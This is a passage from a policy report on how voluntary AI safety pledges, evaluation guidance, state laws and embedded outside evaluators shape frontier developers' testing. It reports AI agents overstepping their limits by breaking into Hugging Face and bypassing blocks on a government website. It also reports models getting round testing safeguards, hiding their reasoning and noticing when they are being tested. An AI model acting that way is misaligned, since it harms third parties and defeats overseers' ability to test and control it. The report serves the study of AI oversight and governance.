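| Third-party evaluators | An evaluator follows the guidance when it tests a model | An access agreement or an audit law requires the evaluation |

### Testing agreements

An institute that tests an unreleased model can tell the developer about a weakness before customers use the model. But agreeing to the testing does not commit the developer to following the institute's advice. The agreement would need to include that commitment, such as a promise to fix certain flaws before release.

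The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge what companies have promised the government, and a company could depart from the framework without the public noticing. The government can also restrict access to models, as it did in June when it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, SecurityWeek reported.

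Testing just before release may also come too late. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The institute wants to work with developers on practices for this earlier stage, which could later inform formal standards, but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

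### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. They included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for risks it considered intolerable by the Paris summit in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

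The promise about outside testing was weaker. Companies agreed to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", including those by independent evaluators and their home governments. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* called this language "quite soft". In the same discussion, someone from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote that it wanted to test models for biological risks before release, but without a government mandate it was up to each developer to arrange this. METR, another non-profit evaluator, had only run informal pilots with developers, according to a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

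The loose wording made breaches hard to establish. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but did not publish safety information until weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and no body was responsible for settling the dispute.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well 16 companies had kept an earlier pledge, made to the American government from 2023. They used public evidence and a detailed rubric to score each company on the pledge's eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. On protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

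A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. A company with excellent security might have said nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. The scores therefore measure disclosure as well as conduct, and probably underestimate conduct most in areas where companies have good reason for secrecy.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the Seoul pledge itself in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They found frameworks from 12 companies and graded them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company combining the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%. The criteria were demanding, and the people who wrote them came from SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for better risk management. But the 52% figure is useful because it counts only practices that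 at least one company already used or had written down.

### What the Seoul deadline changed

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework, but some would have done so without the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the summit. The pledge had little to do with these three frameworks, although Google DeepMind's staff may have hurried to finish theirs in time.

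The other nine are better evidence that it had an effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in the first half of February 2025, around the deadline. They would be unlikely to publish within about a week of each other if each were following its own timetable. The deadline probably led some companies to publish their frameworks earlier, and may have led others to write frameworks they otherwise wouldn't have. It isn't possible to tell from the dates alone which companies would have published a year later anyway.

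The deadline required little of signatories. xAI published a draft, promised a final version within three months, and missed that date. Eight signatories, including Mistral AI, had published nothing the researchers could count. The pledge therefore had more effect on whether signatories published documents than on what those documents contained.

After the Paris summit, Olson argued that governments should have turned the earlier voluntary commitments into requirements to test models and share the results (*Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*). Europe and several American states have since made parts of those commitments compulsory, so a framework that a company publishes today is much weaker evidence of the Seoul summit's influence.

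### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety is the newest and most detailed pledge. It came out of a meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, with about 50 participants in person or by video. The American Treasury secretary and representatives of the UN and the OECD attended, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

Governments have published different lists of who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names these signatories:

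- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Civil society:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri.

A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, left out Sakana AI, and listed no civil society groups. Canada had noted that the declaration was open to new endorsements, so the three states may have joined late. But the nine states on the Dutch list are the same nine whose leaders attended the meeting, and an official could have confused the two groups. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also lists Japan among the first to endorse the text. The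 six states on both lists certainly endorsed it.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted. xAI does not appear on either list. Google, Meta and xAI had signed the earlier pledge in Seoul, so the Paris Call covers fewer of the leading developers. Some companies that signed it, such as the video company Synthesia, do not build the kind of model that worries governments most.

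The signatories made promises on seven main subjects:

| Subject | Promise | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Who writes it, and by when |
| Results | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Who runs the repository, and who decides what is sensitive |
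| Disclosure | Developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and support independent evaluation where appropriate | Who judges what is appropriate |
| Shutdown | Developers build ways to stop their models, including during training and internal use | When they must use them |
| Standards | Comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Which standards |
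| Warnings | Share timely information on serious cyber and control incidents | What counts as serious, and how soon to report it |
| Protection | Governments clarify responsibility for large-scale damage and offer whistleblowers confidential channels | What legal form this takes |

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) mentions the Hiroshima Process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork for the common framework. The signatories also recognise that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results more comparable, and more accessible to countries in different regions. This gives the Network a possible role but no task, budget or deadline. Only two of the Network's ten members, Canada and France, are certain to have signed, though the total is four if the Dutch list is right.

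The framework is supposed to cover loss of control and misuse for cyber-attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its scope should be fairly easy to agree on, because several institutes already test for these dangers, but a standard format for results will be harder. The Network's members could not agree on how flexible their own report templates should be, and the Paris signatories include companies whose results would appear next to their competitors'.

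The repository could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. Even if every company withheld its worst findings, a smaller institute could learn a lot from seeing what others had tested and how. But a developer can probably withhold almost any embarrassing result by calling it sensitive. The signatories could limit this by requiring an entry for each evaluation, with the reason for withholding any part of it.

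The signatories promised to support alert systems that build on existing arrangements for responding to incidents. They agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help, and did not decide what it would cover. The promise to have a way of shutting models down is more concrete, and it improves on pledges about released products by including internal use. But a developer could have an effective way to shut a model down and still decide not to use it, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June.

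The promise on standards could matter most. If the French government formally recognised the Network's guidance as a safety standard, Mistral AI would have promised to comply with it strictly, not just to consider it. Breaking the promise would still carry no penalty, but the company could no longer call the guidance optional without contradicting its pledge. No signatory appears to have recognised a standard in this way yet.

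Libnanews (2026) pointed out that the French presidency's communiqué contains neither a timetable nor sanctions. The Seoul commitments had at least set a date. Without a deadline, nobody can show that a company is late in keeping its promises. Libnanews also reports that Britain wants to take international standards to the G20, which it will chair in 2027, while Japan's prime minister stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. The G20 might set the missing deadline. Japan's position suggests that governments will agree more easily on how to test models than on what to do with the results.

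The White House has its own pledge, the Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, so only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed both pledges. A developer that wants to seem cooperative can choose the pledge it prefers, and the evaluators both pledges depend on may face different expectations in Paris and Washington.

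### From voluntary practice to law

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts finished drafting in July 2025, turned several voluntary practices into detailed commitments. A developer that signs its safety chapter must write a safety framework, evaluate its models, report serious incidents and, in most cases, use independent external evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it must still show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

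The code also requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities with methods that are at least state of the art. Officials at the EU AI Office have to decide which methods qualify when they assess a company. They could use the Network's guidance, which would make it part of a legal duty. But a developer could fairly object that the guidance excludes agents and was not meant as a legal test.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and explain how they take account of national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. They must then follow what they have published. If a company committed in its framework to having its testers follow the Network's guidance, and they did not, the state's attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

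The law gives voluntary guidance legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. A lawyer reviewing a draft framework will prefer "we consider relevant guidance" to "we keep a record of every change to a prompt". The law works best where customers, investors or a regulator would notice the weaker wording.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be $300 million for a company with turnover of $10 billion.

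Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will need criteria for judging whether an evaluation was sound. If they adopt the Network's guidance, developers will have to take it seriously, even if no government intended this. But an auditor could just as easily choose an American standard or write its own checklist.

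Recommendations could also reach developers through the courts. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In cases about whether a company was careless, lawyers often compare its conduct with what its industry regards as good practice, so an agreed international document could be useful evidence for either side.

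### Standards and shared tools

Engineers may follow a recommendation without reading it if their software already implements it. The British institute spreads the practice of logging test runs by making it the easiest option. Its testing package, Inspect, logs each run automatically, so evaluators don't have to design a log themselves.

Companies can do the same with their own tools. On 1 December 2026 the chip company Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, which combines shared definitions of risk, evaluations and additional training to correct weaknesses. Nvidia developed it with Microsoft and partners in the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Anyone can download the tools. The testing company Artificial Analysis has built the definitions into a public leaderboard that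 compares models on safety. The leaderboard tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests, so a model cannot earn a good score by refusing everything.

The Network took seven months to agree on its first guidance and has left safeguard tests for later. An industry group can release working software for such tests while ten governments are still discussing the text. Developers may then adopt the industry's definitions, and the institutes would have to fit their guidance around them. This would save a lot of duplicated work, but the companies that make the models would have decided which risks the tests cover.

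Developers have to follow a standard or use a tool only when a law or contract requires it. A bank could refuse to buy a model unless the developer had tested it with certain software, and a regulator could accept the results as evidence of compliance. Without such a requirement, a developer can leave out any test that its model does badly on.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The Network wrote its guidance mainly for third-party evaluators, who gained much closer access to two leading developers in late 2026. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give METR's staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all the evidence about its safety work, because some would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders who can see that evidence are supposed to tell the public what it shows.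 A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, with access close to that of the company's own risk teams | No approval needed; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | A narrow review | Needs the company's approval |
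| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls | Six staff for four months, with selected models and records | Two reports; the company may request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring during the largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments | Reports to follow |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site | Findings for the company and the public |
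| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models during training | Researchers on site | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

(Reinforcement learning is a form of training that rewards a model for good results.)

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. Those at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and don't need permission. METR, at the highest level, has company laptops and office space but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require certain redactions, which METR can publicly dispute, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

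In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* under these terms. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. METR also said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, arguing that publishing it could help other developers go faster. The arrangement let an outsider correct a developer in public, but readers have to trust METR about much of the evidence.

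OpenAI's programme is more limited. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

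The rules on conversations could make a real difference. For example, an engineer might tell someone from Apollo that a change in training has taught a model to hide its reasoning. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi. Readers would then know that something was missing but not what.

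OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out in advance what Transluce's staff would examine and under what conditions. This openness makes the limits of each assessment much easier to criticise.

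The contracts require developers to provide access, but not to follow any advice, and a company can decline to renew its contract when it ends. Developers still choose their evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they assess. It has held early talks with Hugging Face, but Nvidia, which makes its own models and sells chips to other developers, is expected to buy Hugging Face. Audits in Illinois will make some outside scrutiny compulsory, but that alone does not make the auditors independent.

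The Network's guidance probably did little to bring this about. Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedded evaluators in September, after the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI followed. Both companies linked the work to the White House Accord. ITPro concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI's hand, while thezvi thought that nobody had forced the company. Either account explains OpenAI's decision without the Network. The guidance could, however, affect how the evaluators now do their work.

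Recommendations are most likely to reach frontier developers through METR. It lists a partnership with the British institute, technical assistance to the EU AI Office, and earlier pilot assessments with five developers. Its staff can therefore bring the institutes' methods to companies and report back what the companies have learned, as far as confidentiality allows. The companies have also given METR access to their models and let it use them for free, so it is not fully independent.

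### One recommendation, followed to its end

When evaluators adjust prompts and settings to find out what a model can do, NAAIMES recommends that they document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also recommends that they record the settings they tried and discarded.

Suppose an institute has set aside 60 hacking tasks for making such adjustments. Its record might look like this:

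| Change | Reason | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Starting point | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Explained that the test was authorised | The model had refused 9 tasks | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| Doubled the token limit | The model had run out of space on 7 tasks | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| Asked for a written plan first | The model had made careless mistakes | 30 of 60 (50%), so discarded |

If a developer published only the final score, which comes from a separate set of tasks, it would leave out most of this record. The record shows that the first two changes added 12 solved tasks without making the model more capable. Another evaluator could also see from it that nobody had tried giving the model better tools, and might reasonably suspect that the model's true ability was higher than the score suggests.

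For agents, the Network refers evaluators to METR's *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations*, published in 2024, more than two years before the Network's document. The protocol already included the instruction to improve an agent on one set of tasks and measure it on another. Here the influence runs mostly from experienced evaluators to the Network, which collected their practices and recommended them to newcomers.

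In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on the danger of AI automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the section relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including Anthropic's internal sets of research tasks, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic's report summarised the results. METR had seen some of the underlying evidence through other work with the company, and tried to mark where this had influenced its conclusions. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

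Only those summaries are public. Anthropic keeps private the records that would show how it adjusted its prompts on the internal tasks and what it tried and discarded. This report could not have followed the Network's advice, which appeared five months later.

The first reports from the embedded evaluators will be a fairer test of the Network's influence. Apollo has promised to describe its methods and the questions it could not assess. If its reports also record each adjustment, that alone will not show that the Network prompted the practice, because Apollo was already an experienced evaluator. Better evidence would be a reference to the guidance or, better still, a change in the habits of an evaluator without that experience.

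In Europe, evidence of whether developers follow the recommendations may exist but not be public. A developer that has signed the EU code must report to the AI Office on how it evaluated a model, and the office can ask for elicitation details if the report omits them. The public will usually see at most a summary.

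## Whether a body without enforcement powers is enough

Anyone who thinks that governments need only share good practice is relying on four premises:

1. National institutes chiefly lack knowledge of good practice.
2. Sharing supplies that knowledge.
3. Governments and developers act on what they learn.
4. Those who do not act cannot undo the gain.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. But even if one of them is weak, a body with enforcement powers would not necessarily do better, because it might lose its most important members or have no reliable tests to enforce.

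### What the institutes lack

In the Network's pilot test, staff at Singapore's institute compared notes with colleagues abroad and found that faulty settings had caused their low maths score. No inspector or law would have helped them find the fault. Newer institutes probably make similar errors that nobody has caught.

Many institutes, however, lack things that other institutes cannot give them. US CAISI lacks money, the British institute depends on foreign companies for access, and France's INESIA has no legal powers. Belmar, the invented country whose laboratory gets models only after release, has the same kind of problem. Suppose the laboratory needs 20 days to test a model and the regulator then takes 30 days to suspend it. A dangerous model would be on the market for 50 days. If Arden taught Belmar to test twice as fast, that would fall to 40 days. If the developer instead gave Belmar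 the model 30 days before release, testing would finish 10 days before release, and the model would be on the market for 20 days.

Defenders of sharing can answer that legal powers are of little use to officials who cannot tell a good test from a bad one. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, went further and argued that nobody can effectively regulate a technology that people do not yet fully understand, according to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026). But regulators do not always need full understanding. They have approved medicines whose mechanism nobody could explain, because trials had measured their effects on patients. Regulators do need reliable tests, and AI still has few of them.

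Almost every institute is short of knowledge, but this is the main shortage only for an institute that already has access to models and a government willing to act on the results.

### What sharing can supply

Knowledge of how to test AI systems spreads easily because most of it is not secret. The advice to keep separate questions for the final score, for example, is as easy to follow in Nairobi as in London.

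Institutes cannot share methods that nobody has yet. For example, there is no good way to measure how often a model notices that it is in a test. The most important facts also often concern one particular model, and only its developer has them. Before the Hugging Face breach, staff at OpenAI had warnings that no outsider knew about, so an institute could have mastered every published method and still not known that anything was wrong.

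A right to demand documents would help with this, but officials must know enough to ask for the right ones, and the law may prevent them from sharing what they receive with other countries. The results of the EU AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic will be one of the best available tests of how much important information companies leave out when they choose what to share.

### Whether anyone acts

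Developers sometimes take advice from bodies that cannot compel them. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported vulnerabilities that the British institute found in their models, and the Seoul pledge probably led some companies to publish safety frameworks sooner. Governments are also moving in similar directions without a common authority. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* compares rules and frameworks from several countries and finds a shared instinct that someone should test for the same few dangers before release. Common fears could explain this similarity just as well as shared practice.

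These steps cost the companies fairly little. There seems to be no public case of a developer delaying an important release, at real commercial cost, because a body without enforcement powers advised it to. Similarly, in peer review, governments complied most reliably with the FATF when banks made noncompliance expensive.

Competition makes it harder for companies to follow advice that would slow them down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his company would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each system safe, but he also called the problem "bigger than any one company", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Yoshua Bengio, who spoke at the same meeting, rejected the idea that companies are trapped. He said the race "is not a law of nature" but a result of the companies'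 choices.

If Bengio is right, good advice could still change those choices. Defenders of voluntary bodies can also point out that others may enforce what the Network only recommends. The EU's code and several American state laws already turn some voluntary practices into duties. This is a good reply, but it partly concedes that enforcement is needed, because the advice then works with the help of enforcement elsewhere.

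### What one careless developer can undo

A developer that ignores good practice can harm people in countries that follow it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and bypassed blocks on an Australian government website. How much such a developer reduces the overall gain in safety depends on how it behaves once everyone else becomes more careful.

Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance of causing a serious incident in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is about 18%. Now suppose nine of the ten adopt better practices, which cut their risk to 0.5% each.

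| Yearly risk at the tenth developer | Chance of at least one serious incident |
|---|---|
| 2%, as before | 6% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 15% | 19% |

Most of the gain remains if the tenth developer carries on as before. The gain shrinks if that developer takes more risks, perhaps to overtake rivals that now spend longer on tests, and it disappears at about 14.5%. The calculation also counts all incidents as equally bad, but if the tenth developer has the most capable model, its incidents could do more harm than all the others combined.

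Critics of voluntary bodies are right that this premise is fragile. But a treaty does not bind a country that refuses to join, so a careless developer there could undo the treaty's gains too. Enforcement powers help only if they reach the developers that hold out, either through their own governments or through the markets where they sell.

### The Call for Control

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers proposed a stronger institution. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, organised the proposal, which warned that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. It called for companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and for governments to coordinate standards,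 share reports of serious incidents and help every region get access to trusted evaluation.

Norway and Finland also invited UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when an AI model crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). A few days earlier, he had told the Norwegian news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

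Setting standards would be the least new function, since the Network already writes guidance. Nobody checks across borders whether developers keep their safety commitments. Governments can meet whenever they like, but they have not agreed on any event that would require them to. The Security Council discussed the dangers of frontier AI two months after OpenAI announced that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and only because France held the presidency and chose the subject. With an agreed threshold, a meeting would not depend on which country held the presidency.

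Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the Call is not binding and that its supporters did not create an agency or define any thresholds. The original signatories included leaders from five of the Network's ten members: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU. Kenya also belongs to WAICO, the organisation that China founded, as does Kazakhstan, another signatory, so the idea has some support in both groups. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea were not original signatories. American and Chinese companies make most of the strongest models, so the signatories were proposing checks that would fall mainly on companies outside their own countries.

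Some campaigners thought the Call was too weak. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's appeals but wanted every country to act at once. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) calls for licences before companies develop or release a model, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a ban on domestic sales by companies that fail basic safety requirements. National parliaments could pass all of these laws without a new international body. If enough countries with large markets did so, developers would face real penalties even if the Network remained purely advisory.

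### What verification would add

Verification means checking whether someone has kept a commitment. An evaluation may show that a model cannot break into a company's network. A verifier would also check whether the developer released the same model it tested, ran the test before release, and declared all its other models.

Such checks can change behaviour even if nobody can impose a penalty. Suppose two developers each choose between two more months of testing and an early release. The table gives one developer's payoff on an arbitrary scale, in two situations.

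| Its own choice | If the rival keeps testing | If the rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Keep testing | 3 | 0 |
| Release early, when a head start is worth little | 2 | 1 |
| Release early, when a head start is worth a lot | 4 | 1 |

When a head start is worth little, the developer prefers to keep testing if its rival does too. If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps testing, the developer can expect 3*p* from testing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from an early release. Testing is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. A verifier who could confirm that the rival was still testing would raise *p*, which might make testing the better choice without any fine.

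When a head start is worth a lot, an early release brings 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. That is one point more than testing, however much the developer trusts its rival, so information cannot solve this problem. A penalty of more than one point for releasing early would solve it.

Much of the disagreement about enforcement is over whether developers and governments would accept a shared delay. Amodei's promise to slow down suggests that some company leaders would. President Trump's remarks suggest that his government values its lead more. After talks with Xi Jinping in late September, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

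### What verification would need

A verifier needs a rule precise enough to show whether a developer has broken it. An example is "Run this set of tests, with ten attempts at each task, at least 30 days before release." If the rule is only "Test models adequately", a developer can always argue that its tests were adequate.

Inspectors also need something that is hard to hide. The IAEA can count and seal uranium, but anyone with access to a trained model can copy it like any other large file. Several researchers have proposed checking the chips used for training instead. Yonadav Shavit set out one of the more detailed schemes in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model during training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would rerun parts of the training to check that it produces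 the saved snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large undeclared stock.

A scheme like this could enforce a limit on the size of training runs. The leaders who signed the Call wanted thresholds based on capability, which are harder to check. A developer can make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools, without another large training run. Inspectors would have to measure capability with evaluations, and would face the same difficulties the institutes have had with prompts, settings and models that detect when they are being tested. They would also need agreed rules on how many attempts to allow and who repeats a disputed test.

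Random checks are better at catching repeated violations than a single one. If inspectors examine one in five training runs, a developer that hides ten forbidden runs has about an 89% chance of getting caught. A developer that hides only one has a 20% chance, and with the most dangerous models, one run might be enough to cause serious harm. To guard against such rare but extreme cases, a body would have to examine every large run. That would take many more staff, and the institutes are already short of people who can do this work.

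Developers and governments would also want to protect their secrets from inspectors who might come from rival countries. The IAEA depends on the Security Council to respond when inspectors find a violation, and the United States and China each have a veto there. If an AI body worked the same way, either country could block action against its own companies.

### Proposals modelled on other agencies

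The nuclear comparison has a deeper weakness. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and receive help with civilian nuclear energy, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency would instead have to concentrate on the two countries with the most advanced AI, which are the hardest to pressure.

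*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes a split between people who think nuclear arms control helps to explain strategic competition in AI and others who consider it a distraction from what is new about the technology. The paper also notes that several nuclear treaties have collapsed in recent years. Their history therefore offers lessons on how such agreements fail as well as how they work.

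*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) looks beyond the IAEA and describes four possible bodies: a panel of experts, an organisation that sets standards and might monitor compliance, a partnership to widen access to AI, and a joint project for safety research. The UN Panel now does the first job. The Network does a little of the second by writing guidance, but no international body monitors compliance.

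*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to put pressure on hold-outs. An international organisation would certify countries, not companies, and each government would regulate its own developers. Participating states could refuse to import goods that depend on AI from uncertified countries, or to sell them specialised chips. The design borrows from aviation, shipping and the FATF. Like the FATF, the organisation would have the great advantage that others impose the penalties, but it would also have trouble controlling how much those penalties hurt ordinary people. Refusing to buy American AI would be painful for most governments, which have few alternatives apart from Chinese models.

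### What the governments want

By September 2026, heads of government were discussing AI. In that year's General Assembly debate, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned it, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Security Council had discussed AI before, but its meeting on 23 September was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems.

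The American government wants countries to build their own expertise and institutions and to limit international cooperation to sharing best practices, Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported from that meeting. Kratsios defended this on democratic grounds, saying that Americans' elected representatives will legislate for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). In February he had made an economic argument, that bureaucracy and central control would hold back AI adoption (The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*). A third reason is strategic. Trump believes the United States leads China by at least a year and sees no point in opening up to a rival that is behind.

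The argument from democracy is the strongest of the three. An international regulator would answer to voters only indirectly. But the argument also gives other countries a reason to want some say, since their citizens did not elect the American government but may suffer if an American company loses control of a model. The American government also does not object to all verification. In 2025 Trump proposed a system that would use AI to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*.

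China supports a larger role for the UN. In May its ambassador, Fu Cong, backed both the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue (People's Daily, *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends*). At the Security Council he called for stronger regulation and emergency response, and attacked exclusive groups of countries that force others to take sides. He argued that such groups split technical standards and make systems incompatible, which endangers everyone's security (etnet 經濟通, *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化*, 2026). China has an obvious interest in this argument, because American export controls limit its access to chips, but the point about standards is reasonable. It also applies to the Network, which has no Chinese member. Supporting the UN does not, however, commit a government to letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

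After the talks between Trump and Xi, the US and Chinese governments announced a narrower agreement, with a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a dialogue on AI in November. Each government can want early news of the other's accidents even if it does not want to submit to a common regulator.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the Call the day it was published. A few days earlier, he had warned that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Asianet Newsable (2026). At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November, he asked governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing the risks, with independent oversight. He argued that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would let countries learn from one another instead of facing the same dangers alone, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral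 framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants in Barbados also proposed regional pools of computing power for poorer countries. Such help could persuade governments to accept oversight, much as civilian nuclear technology did in 1968.

Britain and France fall between the Call and the American position. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said companies could not be left to prevent disaster, and promised to seek a single set of global standards through the G20. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted the international community to regulate AI, which he compared to atomic energy, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

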